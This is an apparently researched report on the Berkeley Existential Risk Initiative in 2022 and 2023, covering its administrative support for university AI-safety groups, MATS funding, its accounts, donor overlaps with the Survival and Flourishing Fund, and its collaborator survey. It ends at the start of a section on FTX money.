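# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2022 and 2023

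## What BERI is and how it helps university researchers

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small American charity that gives free administrative help to university researchers who work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It hires people for these researchers, buys equipment and software, and pays for travel and events. Most of the groups it supports work on artificial intelligence. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath ran it as executive director throughout 2022 and 2023. Despite its name, BERI is not part of the University of California, Berkeley, or any other university.

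BERI is a 501(c)(3) public charity under US tax law. American donors can deduct their gifts to it from taxable income, and in exchange BERI must spend the money on charitable purposes and file a public return, the Form 990, each year. BERI's *Transparency* page links to those returns, yearly accounts and bylaws that include a conflict-of-interest policy. BERI is also registered with the Dutch tax authority as a public benefit organisation.

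Critch began as a volunteer director with a full-time research job elsewhere, and wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI. In March 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund gave BERI $14,838, all the money the fund then had, towards the $50,000 Critch had requested. According to the fund's *March 2017* (2017), BERI was attractive because a body outside any university could help several groups and move faster than a university can. In July BERI received $403,890 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures and now called Coefficient Giving. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy added $150,000 of general support, which BERI may spend on any of its work, to help it find new groups to assist. Bernath had arrived by then, though sources differ on when he took charge. FAR.AI's profile, *Sawyer Bernath*, lists him as executive director from 2019, while the EA Forum's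 *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry gives 2020. BERI valued its total help to university groups at over $1 million in its May 2020 notice, *BERI seeking new collaborators*, and at over $4 million two years later in *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)*.

### Why a group with money still needs help

A university research group is usually not a legal entity and has no bank account of its own. When it wins a grant, the money goes to the university, which employs the staff, signs the contracts and makes purchases under its own rules. A professor with plenty of funding can therefore still be unable to pay a freelance programmer at a week's notice.

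In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), gave examples of how BERI helps university researchers. It hires software engineers, graphic designers and copy editors, and once hired a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. It also pays for monthly software subscriptions and contractors in other countries, and buys from suppliers that a university does not support. These purchases are inexpensive by the standards of a research budget, but they are awkward for a university because they are small, urgent or foreign, and a procurement office works best with large, predictable orders from vendors it already knows.

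At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California manages, contracting a consultant takes at least three weeks, according to the guidebook for Cyclotron Road, a programme for scientists who are starting companies. The consultant may not begin until the procurement office has issued a purchase order. Teams that use the laboratory's own staff must budget three times the salary rate to cover overheads. A national laboratory is stricter than most campuses, and BERI's groups may not have faced these exact rules. But BERI exists to cut delays of roughly this size, from three weeks to two days.

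The early examples BERI gives of its work come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. University staff could not help set up CHAI's first workshop, held in 2017 at short notice and outside office hours, so BERI hired an event coordinator who could be there. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI went through the university's process for hiring one. Until then Smitha Milli, who was about to begin a doctorate, had looked after the website herself. In a testimonial that BERI (2017) included in its grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, she reported that the developer usually finished a request the same day. BERI chose these testimonials for a funding bid, so they are not a fair sample. The obstacle BERI described is easier to credit because outsiders saw it too. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), its public note on the July grant,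 Open Philanthropy explained that it made the grant because academic institutions often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support.

Besides speed, BERI offered help with useful work that does nothing for an academic career, since universities reward published research. In its proposal, BERI gave the examples of turning a lab's code into a public software package and reproducing other people's results in a form the lab could use. A doctoral student gains little from spending months on either job, but an engineer who hopes to work in industry may be glad to have a finished product to show, and BERI could hire one. BERI also hoped to improve morale, on the theory that researchers work better when they see someone going out of their way to help.

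None of this is specific to existential risk. In the same 2022 post, Bernath asked whether researchers on global poverty or animal welfare could use a similar service. He considered whether existential-risk researchers confuse university systems more than others do, but thought it unlikely. Peter Wildeford replied with another possible explanation, that people who care about the long-run future do much more of their work inside universities, in centres big enough to need large contracts. Bernath answered that such a service would not have to depend on big centres, since BERI already helped individual professors.

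### One request from start to finish

Suppose a machine-learning lab at an American university is a BERI "collaborator", meaning a research group or academic that BERI has agreed to support. A donor has given BERI a $20,000 collaboration grant, which BERI must spend on this lab alone. A doctoral student in the lab needs a programmer for 80 hours to clean up an experiment's code so that other labs can run it. The lab and all the dollar figures are imaginary, but the procedure follows BERI's 2017 proposal and the ordinary duties of an American charity.

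1. The student writes to BERI with the particular gap she wants to fill, and they discuss whether BERI can fill it.
2. BERI's executive director decides, with advice from outside advisers where needed. BERI set two tests for a task in 2017: its impact, and its "replaceability", which is roughly whether someone else would do the job if BERI did not.
3. BERI makes the checks that its charitable status requires. The work has to serve its charitable purpose, the pay has to be reasonable, and nobody who controls BERI may profit improperly from the deal. The donor's restriction has to cover the expense. BERI must also settle whether the programmer is an employee or an independent contractor, which determines who handles the payroll taxes. Close daily direction by the lab would point towards employment.
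4. BERI hires the programmer and signs the contract. Its policy in 2017 was to try people out on small jobs, typically for two months, before offering them anything larger. The programmer takes daily instructions from the lab, but the university's personnel and purchasing offices have no part in the arrangement.
5. The programmer bills BERI for 80 hours at $50, or $4,000. BERI pays and sets the cost against the collaboration grant, which leaves $16,000 for the lab's next requests. Had there been no such grant, BERI could have used general support. The lab pays nothing in either case.

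Software and travel take fewer steps. BERI can hold a subscription itself and pay the monthly charge, or reimburse a researcher who has already paid. It offers an Uber account for local trips. Its July 2023 call for applicants, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, lists the account among common examples of support, along with equipment, software, food and expert help.

It is less certain how closely the executive director still examined each task by 2022. The 2017 rule suited a charity with one or two partners. With 14 groups, judging the impact of every taxi ride would have made BERI too slow to be useful, so it presumably made its main judgement earlier, when it accepted a group whose mission fitted its own. It could then give the group wide latitude over what it needed. BERI therefore had to exercise some of the caution that makes a university slow, both in choosing groups and in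 its bookkeeping.

Actual grants follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator for CHAI's own computing cluster. Smaller donors restricted their gifts similarly. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, in its 2021 entry for the charity Founders Pledge, lists the money as being for CHAI and research groups at Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford.

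### Services, grants and fiscal sponsorship

Two better-known arrangements resemble this one. In ordinary grantmaking, a charity gives money away and the recipient spends it. In fiscal sponsorship, a charity lends its legal status to an outside project so that the project can accept tax-deductible gifts without becoming a charity itself. The table gives the usual form of each.

| Arrangement | Who receives the donor's money | Who hires and buys | Who is legally responsible for the project |
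|---|---|---|---|
| BERI's service to a university group | BERI | BERI | The university, with BERI answerable for its own hires and purchases |
| Grant | The grantmaker, which passes it on | The recipient | The recipient |
| Fiscal sponsorship | The sponsor | The sponsor, for the project | The sponsor |

BERI's help works because BERI keeps the money and spends it for the researchers. A grant to a university lab would do little about the problem BERI addresses, because the money would go into the university's accounts and be subject to the university's rules.

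BERI has also made grants. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records a grants programme that opened in September 2017 with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits concerned with risks from AI. In January 2018, BERI gave $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills and wanted to buy a permanent venue. These recipients were independent organisations that could do their own hiring and buying, so they needed cash. BERI later discontinued the programme.

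In practice, BERI's help sometimes took the form of money. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021) describes a $210,000 grant for BERI to provide stipends to summer research fellows of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a research and teaching programme at Stanford University. In such a case, BERI mainly distributes the money, which students receive much as they would from any fellowship.

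Fiscal sponsorship differs from BERI's help for university groups mainly in who is responsible for the work. A sponsored project is part of the sponsor, which is responsible for everything the project does. A university lab is already part of a legal entity, and BERI's help depends on the group's place there. One respondent to BERI's January 2022 survey complained of having to move operations elsewhere after leaving an organisation that BERI supported. BERI's public description was slow to reflect this difference. Until July 2022, its entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, described BERI as taking on "ethical and legal responsibility" for important projects, which sounds like sponsorship. Bernath, writing as sawyer (2022), replaced that with free services and support for university research groups. BERI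 now does offer fiscal sponsorship, and its 2026 home page lists sponsored projects separately from university collaborations.

### The people who ran it

Most people on BERI's payroll do not run the organization, so its headcount can be misleading. The programmer in the example above would be employed by BERI but spend the working day on a lab's project. The few people who run BERI, its core staff, choose collaborators, raise money, manage the accounts and arrange the hiring of everyone else.

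In its 2017 proposal, BERI budgeted $162,490 for its own core operations over a year and a half, about 40% of the $403,890 that Open Philanthropy granted. The other $241,400 was for contractors who would work with CHAI. Because BERI's service is free to its users, donors also have to pay for its core operations.

BERI's core staff mostly do small, varied tasks. Elizabeth Cooper, deputy director from 2023, reviewed a year of her time records for *BERI is Hiring* (2024). Direct support of university groups took 35% of her hours: check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchases. General management took 23%, and finance took 15%, including credit card approvals, budgets and preparation for the annual audit. In one two-week period she logged 80 entries, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours. About half of the work was unplanned, and much of that was new requests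 from collaborators. The figures are from after the start of 2022, but the kind of work had probably changed little.

In January 2022 BERI had one core employee, Bernath, and, by its own count, 14 university collaborations. That July, sawyer (2022) advertised for a second core employee in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*, and noted that everyone BERI had hired in the three years since he arrived worked inside a particular research group.

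Three of the partnerships were old. CHAI, the first and closest partner, dates from 2016. According to CHAI (2020), it has its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell, and it studies how to keep AI systems under control. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge covers a wider range of subjects. According to its job notice *Deputy Director (Fixed Term, 3 years)* (2021), it had about 30 staff, who studied pandemics and climate change as well as AI and advised policymakers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, worked on large questions about humanity's long-term prospects, including AI. In 2017, FHI and BERI were already developing a few small projects, and FHI's director of research hoped for BERI's help.

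Any of the 14 groups could bring Bernath a request at any time, and he had no deputy to help him handle them. The number of groups had grown to 22 by the time he advertised for a deputy in July.

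## Which research groups BERI supported, and with what

BERI held open application rounds in 2022 and 2023. Bernath announced the first on 17 May 2022, in *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)*, and gave applicants until 26 June. Research groups and individuals could apply if they had a university affiliation and worked on "longtermist" projects, which aim to improve the far future. Cooper and Bernath opened the second round on 14 July 2023 and closed it on 31 August. In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, they dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for academics whose research fitted BERI's mission. They called successful applicants trial collaborators, who received limited support at first.

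Both rounds offered eligibility for BERI's free services, not cash or a fixed budget. BERI had to find the money for each request, so admitting a group that turned out to need little help was inexpensive.

In January 2022, before the first round, BERI asked 58 people at its existing collaborations what difference its help had made, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have taken longer or required more effort from them. Only one respondent thought BERI had slowed anything down. These figures probably overstate BERI's impact, since it wrote mainly to people it had helped recently and about half of them did not answer. The averages also count a researcher with one small purchase the same as a centre with dozens of projects.

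### From 14 groups to 37

BERI had 14 university collaborations at the time of that survey. Bernath, posting as sawyer, counted 22 research groups on 18 July 2022, and BERI (2024) reported 37 university groups at the start of 2024. All three figures count university partners, so they are roughly comparable, but they are poor measures of size because CHAI, with its faculty, students and interns, counts as one group, and so does a single professor. BERI also did not separate trial collaborators from established ones in its 2024 figure. If it included trial collaborators, some of the growth consists of groups that had received little help by then.

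Bernath reported the first increase, to 22 groups, only 22 days after applications closed, so either BERI chose very quickly or it had admitted most of the eight extra groups by another route that spring.

The later figures are consistent, but only narrowly. BERI reported that it took on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. If the eight groups added in the first half of 2022 were all new, BERI must have added at least 16 in 2023. Adding 16 to 22 gives 38, one more than BERI reported, so at least one group must have left. Any new groups added in the second half of 2022 must have been offset by further departures.

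Bernath advertised for a deputy director in July 2022. He wanted someone early or midway through a career, with some experience of operations, and preferred a person in New York, where he lived, though he would accept remote work. Cooper had been deputy director for 18 months when she wrote *BERI is Hiring* in autumn 2024, so she must have started in about spring 2023, some nine months after the advertisement. She had a strong background in finance and accounting, and took on much more of BERI's accounting than the job had originally included. Her arrival doubled the full-time core staff to two, but the number of groups kept rising. BERI had 14 groups for each core employee in January 2022, 22 that July, and between 18 and 19 at the start of 2024.

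Open Philanthropy then gave BERI $70,000 to admit a larger group of collaborators in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* dates the grant to October 2023, less than two months after applications closed. The money probably let BERI accept some applicants from that round it would otherwise have turned down.

### SERI and MATS

BERI handled its largest sums in this period for ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). MATS trains people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Scholars attend talks and workshops, do their own research under a mentor, and get to know the alignment researchers in Berkeley.

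BERI's work with SERI is older than its work on MATS. In the first half of 2021, Jaan Tallinn planned to give the collaboration $333,000 and Jed McCaleb planned to give it $14,000, according to the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In each SFF round, a few evaluators estimate the value of giving more money to each applicant, a computer program turns their estimates into suggested amounts, and the donors make the final adjustments. SFF's published figures are recommendations, and the donors may never have paid some of them.

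SERI also ran a summer fellowship that matched students with mentors in existential-risk research. In June 2022 BERI received $400,000 for the fellowship, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*. That was nearly double the $210,000 BERI received for the fellows' stipends in 2021.

Open Philanthropy began funding MATS in November 2021. In April 2022 it supported the second cohort through three grants to BERI. It revised the total for these grants in January 2023, so the amount it first approved may have been different. From the third cohort onwards, it split its MATS funding between BERI and AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people start careers in AI safety.

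| Part of MATS | Date of grants to BERI | To BERI | To AI Safety Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cohort | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | – |
| Third cohort | November 2022 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 |
| Fourth cohort | June 2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 |
| Winter 2023–24 programme | November 2023 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 |

BERI received about $6.1 million of this $9.6 million, but its share varied widely. For the third cohort, Open Philanthropy gave BERI twice as much as for the second, and gave AI Safety Support three-quarters as much as it gave BERI. For the fourth cohort, it gave most of the money to AI Safety Support and only about a quarter to BERI (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0*).

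BERI received its largest MATS payment in November 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)*. Good Ventures did not say which cohort the money was for, but the date fits the winter programme. Open Philanthropy funded AI Safety Support to work with BERI on that programme. The payment was almost 38 times the $70,000 that BERI had received a month earlier to expand its whole university programme.

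BERI's own running total seems low compared with these sums. BERI put its lifetime support for university groups at over $4 million in May 2022 and over $6 million in July 2023, a rise of about $2 million. Its grant for the third MATS cohort alone was about that much. BERI may have rounded down, or it may have left out money it passed on as stipends.

Other funders supported MATS too. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $316,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022 for what was then an eight-week programme. It does not name BERI as the recipient, so this money cannot safely be added to BERI's total.

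In late 2023 BERI was also due to receive $885,000 for MATS through SFF as a "speculation grant", which SFF awards before a round has finished. The evaluators in the main round later recommended only $48,000 for the programme (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Lightspeed Grants, a parallel scheme that Tallinn also funded, recommended $297,818. Under SFF's rules, the larger speculation grant replaced both amounts. The later evaluators may have thought less of MATS, or may have thought it already had enough money. Lightspeed Grants also recommended $282,300 for MATS London Ltd, with BERI as the receiving charity.

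The funders describe this as a collaboration and do not specify who did what. SERI most likely chose the scholars and mentors and organised the teaching, while BERI held the money, hired staff and paid stipends and bills. BERI had done much the same for SERI's summer fellows in 2021. The grant notes also omit the number of scholars, so readers cannot calculate the cost per scholar from them.

MATS seems to have separated from SERI between June and November 2023. SERI was still BERI's partner in the June grant, but AI Safety Support had replaced it by November. The programme had also changed its name to "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" and added AI governance and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. SFF's late-2023 list still has it under SERI's name, perhaps because the application was older. MATS still depended on BERI, which was receiving most of Open Philanthropy's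 money for the programme.

### CHAI and CSER

BERI bought computers and paid people for CHAI. The largest item was the computing cluster, for which Open Philanthropy granted $1,126,160 in February 2022, according to Good Ventures. The part-time administrator mattered because someone has to install software, repair faults and divide the cluster's time among users, and a doctoral student might otherwise end up doing it.

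Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. It made this award after the February 2022 grant, but the exact date is unclear. Some or all of the money may have been spent on interns after 2023.

Open Philanthropy specified what its grants were for, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended general support for the BERI–CHAI collaboration, which BERI could use for whatever CHAI needed. SFF's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $168,000 for the collaboration, and its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $631,000, including a $150,000 advance. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants* also lists the collaboration, but without an amount. The institute was one of the two funders in SFF's early-2023 round, so its grant may well be part of the $631,000.

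*CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) reports that CHAI added three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated faculty members and two graduate students in a year. Its student researchers published 32 papers in the same period. In one project, CHAI researchers found a simple strategy that beat Go programs stronger than any human player. The grant records do not link any of the papers to machines that BERI bought, but much of this research involves training neural networks or looking for their weaknesses, and both take a lot of computing.

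There is little public record of BERI's work for CSER in 2022 and 2023. BERI's *Mission* (2021) named CSER as a collaborator alongside CHAI and FHI, and SFF recommended $37,000 for the BERI–CSER collaboration that year. SFF listed nothing for the collaboration in any of its four rounds in 2022 and 2023. The first of those rounds, described in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), included no BERI collaborations.

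BERI may still have helped CSER. SFF recommended $495,000 for BERI's work with FHI in early 2021 and, as with CSER, listed nothing for it in 2022 or 2023, so BERI could have been spending earlier donations on both. CSER also had less need of BERI to receive American gifts, because in the 2021 round SFF recommended $145,000 for CSER itself, payable to Cambridge in America, a charity that raises money for the university. The two organisations stayed in touch. Cooper was a visiting researcher at CSER from March 2024 to February 2025, and CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper* describes plans for her to help its managers with fundraising, diversity and building up the field. But this was after 2023, so it doesn't show what BERI bought or whom it hired for CSER in 2022 and 2023.

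### Smaller collaborations

David Krueger's AI research group at Cambridge shows why a well-funded group might still want BERI's help. In 2021 SFF recommended $1 million from Tallinn for the group, payable to Cambridge in America. Open Philanthropy still gave BERI $40,000 in April 2022 to work with Krueger, and by August 2023 it had raised the grant to $140,050. BERI could spend this money without going through the university.

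Some donations covered a single piece of research. One paid for a project led by Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, to build a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* lists it as $40,000 over three years from June 2022, although Open Philanthropy revised the amount in 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group and $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory. Both grants may fall outside 2022 and 2023. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's $10,000 a year would cover software, travel and perhaps a few weeks of a contractor's time, but not a member of staff.

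BERI's work on AI standards went beyond administration. A standard can make a risk-management framework, which is a set of procedures for finding and reducing a technology's dangers, common practice across an industry. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 for work on AI standards in April 2022, and the EA Forum's page on BERI lists an advertisement for a research assistant to help develop them. In early 2023 SFF recommended $522,000 for BERI's collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at Berkeley. In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $713,000 to develop risk-management frameworks and analyse standards, and funded related work at the same centre.

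The Oxford China Policy Lab is a group of researchers at Oxford who study how competition between the United States and China could create global risks, especially through AI. In late 2022 it was due to receive a speculation grant of $13,645 through BERI. A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $252,000 for it from the Future of Life Institute, again through BERI.

By 2026 BERI was supporting more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, according to Cooper, who had become its executive director. She put its 2025 grants at over $8.26 million.

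## Who paid for BERI and what it reported to them

Most of BERI's donors gave collaboration grants, which were tied to one group or programme. General support was much scarcer. It could pay for bookkeeping, an audit, core staff salaries, or a purchase for a professor who had no donor of their own.

American charities must separately report the unspent part of donor-restricted gifts as "net assets with donor restrictions". In its 2023 tax return, BERI reported year-end net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $6.1 million. Donors had restricted $5.4 million of this, or 89%, which left $697,155 for BERI to use as it chose.

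Some of that $697,155 was probably equipment rather than cash. BERI owned equipment worth $558,739, most of it presumably CHAI's computing cluster. American charities usually stop counting equipment as restricted once it is in use, even if a restricted gift paid for it. If BERI followed this practice, it had only about $138,000 that it could spend freely, slightly less than Bernath's pay for the year.

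Bernath earned $141,933 in 2023. Five BERI employees earned more: a policy analyst, two machine-learning engineers, and Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, the co-directors of MATS, which was BERI's most expensive programme.

Open Philanthropy gave BERI $100,000 of general support in 2022, less than Bernath's pay of $116,251 that year. SFF recommended another $60,000 in its second round of 2023. Together these amounts equal about 1% of BERI's revenue over the two years. BERI earned $111,294 in interest and other investment income in 2023, more than Open Philanthropy's grant. It earned that much largely because it was holding so much unspent grant money.

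BERI may have paid its core staff from more than general support. In 2021, when Bernath was the only paid officer, BERI classed about two-thirds of its officers' pay as programme spending, according to the return republished by Siviq, a website that collects charities' filings. That is reasonable, since arranging a lab's purchases is BERI's charitable work. But whether a collaboration grant could pay for Bernath's time depended on what its donor had agreed to.

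### The accounts for 2021 to 2023

BERI's revenue more than doubled in 2022, and its spending doubled in 2023. Grantable, a database of grants and tax filings, lists the same revenue, spending and assets as BERI's tax returns.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.80 million | $6.86 million | $7.27 million |
| Spending | $2.45 million | $3.43 million | $6.95 million |
| Total assets at year end | $2.45 million | $6.02 million | $6.99 million |
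| Restricted net assets at year end | $1.90 million | $5.08 million | $5.42 million |
| Unrestricted net assets at year end | $0.47 million | $0.72 million | $0.70 million |
| Employees | 13 | 17 | 30 |

Most of the rise in revenue in 2022 came from four Open Philanthropy awards, for CHAI's cluster, Stanford's summer fellowships, and the second and third MATS cohorts. They total $4.6 million, which is two-thirds of the year's revenue if BERI recorded all of them in 2022.

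BERI finished 2022 with a surplus of $3.4 million. Its restricted balance grew by $3.2 million that year, so BERI already owed nearly all of the surplus to particular projects. For example, Open Philanthropy awarded the grant for the third MATS cohort in November, and BERI probably paid most of that cohort's bills in 2023.

MATS cost $3.72 million in 2023, more than half of BERI's spending. BERI's travel costs rose from $324,000 to $1.57 million and its rent and other premises costs from $109,000 to $434,000, as one would expect from a programme that brought scholars together for ten weeks at a time. BERI also recorded $389,745 in returned grants. This was probably money from FTX, and BERI later announced that it had returned all its FTX money.

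Without MATS, BERI's growth was much smaller. It spent $2.48 million on its other university collaborations in 2023, 35% more than the $1.83 million it spent on all its collaborations in 2021. The number of groups rose from 14 to 37 between the start of 2022 and the start of 2024, so most of the new ones must have made little use of BERI's services. BERI spent only $220,664 on all its trial collaborators in 2023, about 3% of its total spending.

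BERI's assets were also temporarily high. In 2024 they fell to $4.5 million, and BERI transferred $1.52 million to MATS Research, a separate charity, according to Siviq's copy of that year's return.

### The donors behind the money

In July 2022, Bernath added a breakdown of all the funding BERI had received since 2017 to its EA Forum entry. He listed over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $1.6 million from SFF, $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund and about $5 million from other funders. The FTX Future Fund made the FTX Foundation's grants for long-term causes.

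The amounts for Tallinn and SFF may overlap, because Tallinn supplies much of the money that SFF's rounds distribute. Another research group, AI Impacts, thanked Tallinn for giving it $546,000 "through" SFF (Stewart and Grace 2022). Someone compiling a list of donors could list such a gift under either name, or accidentally under both. Bernath added the figure for Tallinn after other editors had taken the $1.6 million from SFF's announcements, so he may not have subtracted one from the other.

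BERI's tax returns show revenue of $15.6 million from 2017 to the end of 2021, and Open Philanthropy awarded it at least $2.5 million more in the first half of 2022, which makes about $18.1 million. Bernath's five figures add up to $17 million if they are separate, and to $15.4 million if Tallinn's total already includes all the SFF money. The comparison suggests that the figures are separate, but it is too rough to settle the matter because most of the five are minimums and some of the 2022 awards may have reached BERI after July.

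BERI received more than half of that revenue, $8.3 million, in 2017, its first year. It spent more than it received in each of the next three years, partly on grants to other organisations, and its assets had fallen to $2.1 million by the end of 2020. Bernath's lifetime totals are therefore a poor guide to who was funding BERI in 2022, when Open Philanthropy was by far its largest known funder.

Tax filings by the organisations that paid BERI are harder to interpret. Grantable lists $5.2 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 and $4.8 million in 2023, about 76% and 70% of BERI's contributions. The foundation manages donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants, so its filings don't identify the person or organisation that chose BERI. Most of the 2022 money probably came from Open Philanthropy, whose known awards to BERI that year add up to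 close to the same amount. Founders Pledge paid BERI $1.6 million in 2021 for collaborations that included Stanford, CSER and FHI. SFF had recommended money for all three that year, so much of this probably came from Tallinn.

### BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Readers sometimes mistook BERI and SFF for parts of one organisation, with some reason. SFF named two advisers on its website: Critch, who was BERI's founder and board chair, and Eric Rogstad, who was BERI's treasurer until Jess Riedel replaced him in 2021. Until then, both advisers sat on BERI's three-person board.

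Money had also passed between the two circles. In 2021, when BERI wound down its own grants programme, it gave $531,227 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a California charity, for a purpose it recorded as "Survival and Flourishing". BERI described this as money for regranting, meaning that the charity would give it to others. The grant made up more than a fifth of BERI's spending that year. According to its return for 2022, BERI sent another $20,996 for the same purpose that year.

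The overlap matters because BERI applied to SFF for money. An adviser who also chairs an applicant's board has a reason to favour that applicant, and may know more about its needs than about its competitors' needs. Even if the adviser is impartial, a rejected applicant could reasonably wonder whether the decision was fair.

In 2021 a writer described SFF as a fund advised by BERI's board of directors. Bernath, a member of that board, replied that this was not strictly true. He said he had never taken part in SFF's operations or grant evaluations, and he thought doing so would be a major conflict of interest, given how much BERI received through SFF's rounds. He also wondered whether the mistake made other people worry about such conflicts. The writer agreed that the description was out of date and corrected it.

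Bernath's reply is convincing about his own role but does not settle Critch's. Critch still held positions at both organisations after Rogstad had left BERI's board. SFF's procedure gives some protection, since several evaluators assess each applicant and the donors make the final decisions. Critch also took no salary from BERI, and BERI's directors had to sign a statement each year that they had read and would comply with its conflict-of-interest policy. None of this establishes whether Critch stayed out of SFF's discussions of BERI, which would be the most useful thing for a worried donor to know.

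BERI told the tax authorities that two of its three directors were independent, which here mainly means that a director takes no pay from the charity and has no significant business dealings with it. A director can meet that test and still advise one of the charity's funders.

### What BERI told its donors

BERI published an annual report for each year from 2020 to 2023, summarizing all its activities. Its transparency page links to these reports and to audited accounts for the same years. Accountants reviewed the 2019 accounts but did not audit them. A review relies mostly on questioning managers and looking for odd figures, while an audit also tests the records against evidence such as bank statements and invoices.

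The revenue and spending in BERI's 2023 tax return match its audited totals to the dollar. This is good evidence that BERI recorded its money properly, but it does not show whether the research groups used the money well. Bernath did not sign the return until 11 November 2024, more than ten months after the year ended, so donors deciding on gifts could not consult it for most of 2024. This mattered less for restricted grants, because the donor could ask BERI directly how it had spent the money.

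BERI also publishes a list of donors who have agreed to be named, and combines the rest into a single total for each year. Some of the unnamed donors prefer privacy, and others never answered BERI's request for permission or never received one. For those who agreed, BERI tries to give the name a reader would recognise, such as the person who advised a donor-advised fund, even where the legal donor was a foundation. The list can therefore identify people where the tax filings name only an intermediary.

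BERI ended its reports on 2020 and 2021 with predictions about its own activities in the following year, which is unusual for a charity. For 2024 it published both predictions and goals, which it described as a way to support its commitment to transparency and accountability. A charity can be right to aim for a target it will probably miss, so donors can't tell from its goals alone how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

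Predictions are most useful to donors when someone later scores them, but BERI announced its 2024 list without saying how its earlier predictions had turned out. It also mentioned no predictions from its report on 2022. If that report had none, BERI made no public forecast for 2023, when its spending doubled.

### What the collaborator survey can show

BERI's most direct evidence that its help made a difference is its January 2022 survey. Of the 58 people it asked, 28 credited BERI with making 35% of their projects possible and another 54% quicker or easier.

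Averaging across people instead of projects, a simplification that BERI acknowledged in a footnote, can distort these figures badly. Suppose a professor did one project with BERI's help and could not have done it otherwise, while a research centre did 20 and would have lost two. The professor would answer 100% and the centre 10%, for an average of 55%, but only three of the 21 projects, or 14%, would have needed BERI's help. The average could also be too low, if the heaviest users depended on BERI most.

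BERI also reported that it had hindered 1% of projects. Only 23 people answered that question, and 22 of them put the share at zero. The other put it at 20%, which makes the average just under 1%.

The choice of survey recipients probably also made BERI's results look better. BERI had helped 47 of the 58 recipients in 2021, and people who had tried it once and stopped using it were less likely to receive the survey. Grateful recipients were probably more likely to reply. If none of the 30 who didn't reply had needed BERI for any project, the average for the whole group would fall from 35% to 17%. This assumption is deliberately harsh, but 17% would still be a respectable result for a service that mostly handles small purchases and short contracts.

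The respondents were also guessing about what would have happened without BERI. A researcher who got a programmer through BERI can't know whether the university would eventually have provided one. People who get a free service also have some reason to speak well of it. The survey was anonymous, which should have made criticism easier, but respondents offered little. One person's only complaint was that there wasn't more of BERI. Another found its advice "generally 90% good" but wished they had sometimes followed their own intuition instead.

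Several people praised BERI's quick replies, and one described its help with processes that were otherwise "incredibly painful or impossible". These comments fit the 54% figure better than the 35% figure. BERI's contribution to most projects was saving researchers time and trouble. The amount of time saved is unknown, because BERI asked what share of projects it had made easier but not how long each would otherwise have taken.

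## The FTX money, from grant to return

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied most of the money for the FTX Future Fund. The fund opened to the public in late February 2022. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. By September it had committed over $160 million.

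The fund was designed to give money away quickly. It gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff screened the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. Even so, 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up $109 million of the fund's $132 million. BERI's share was small by the fund's standards.

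### What BERI received

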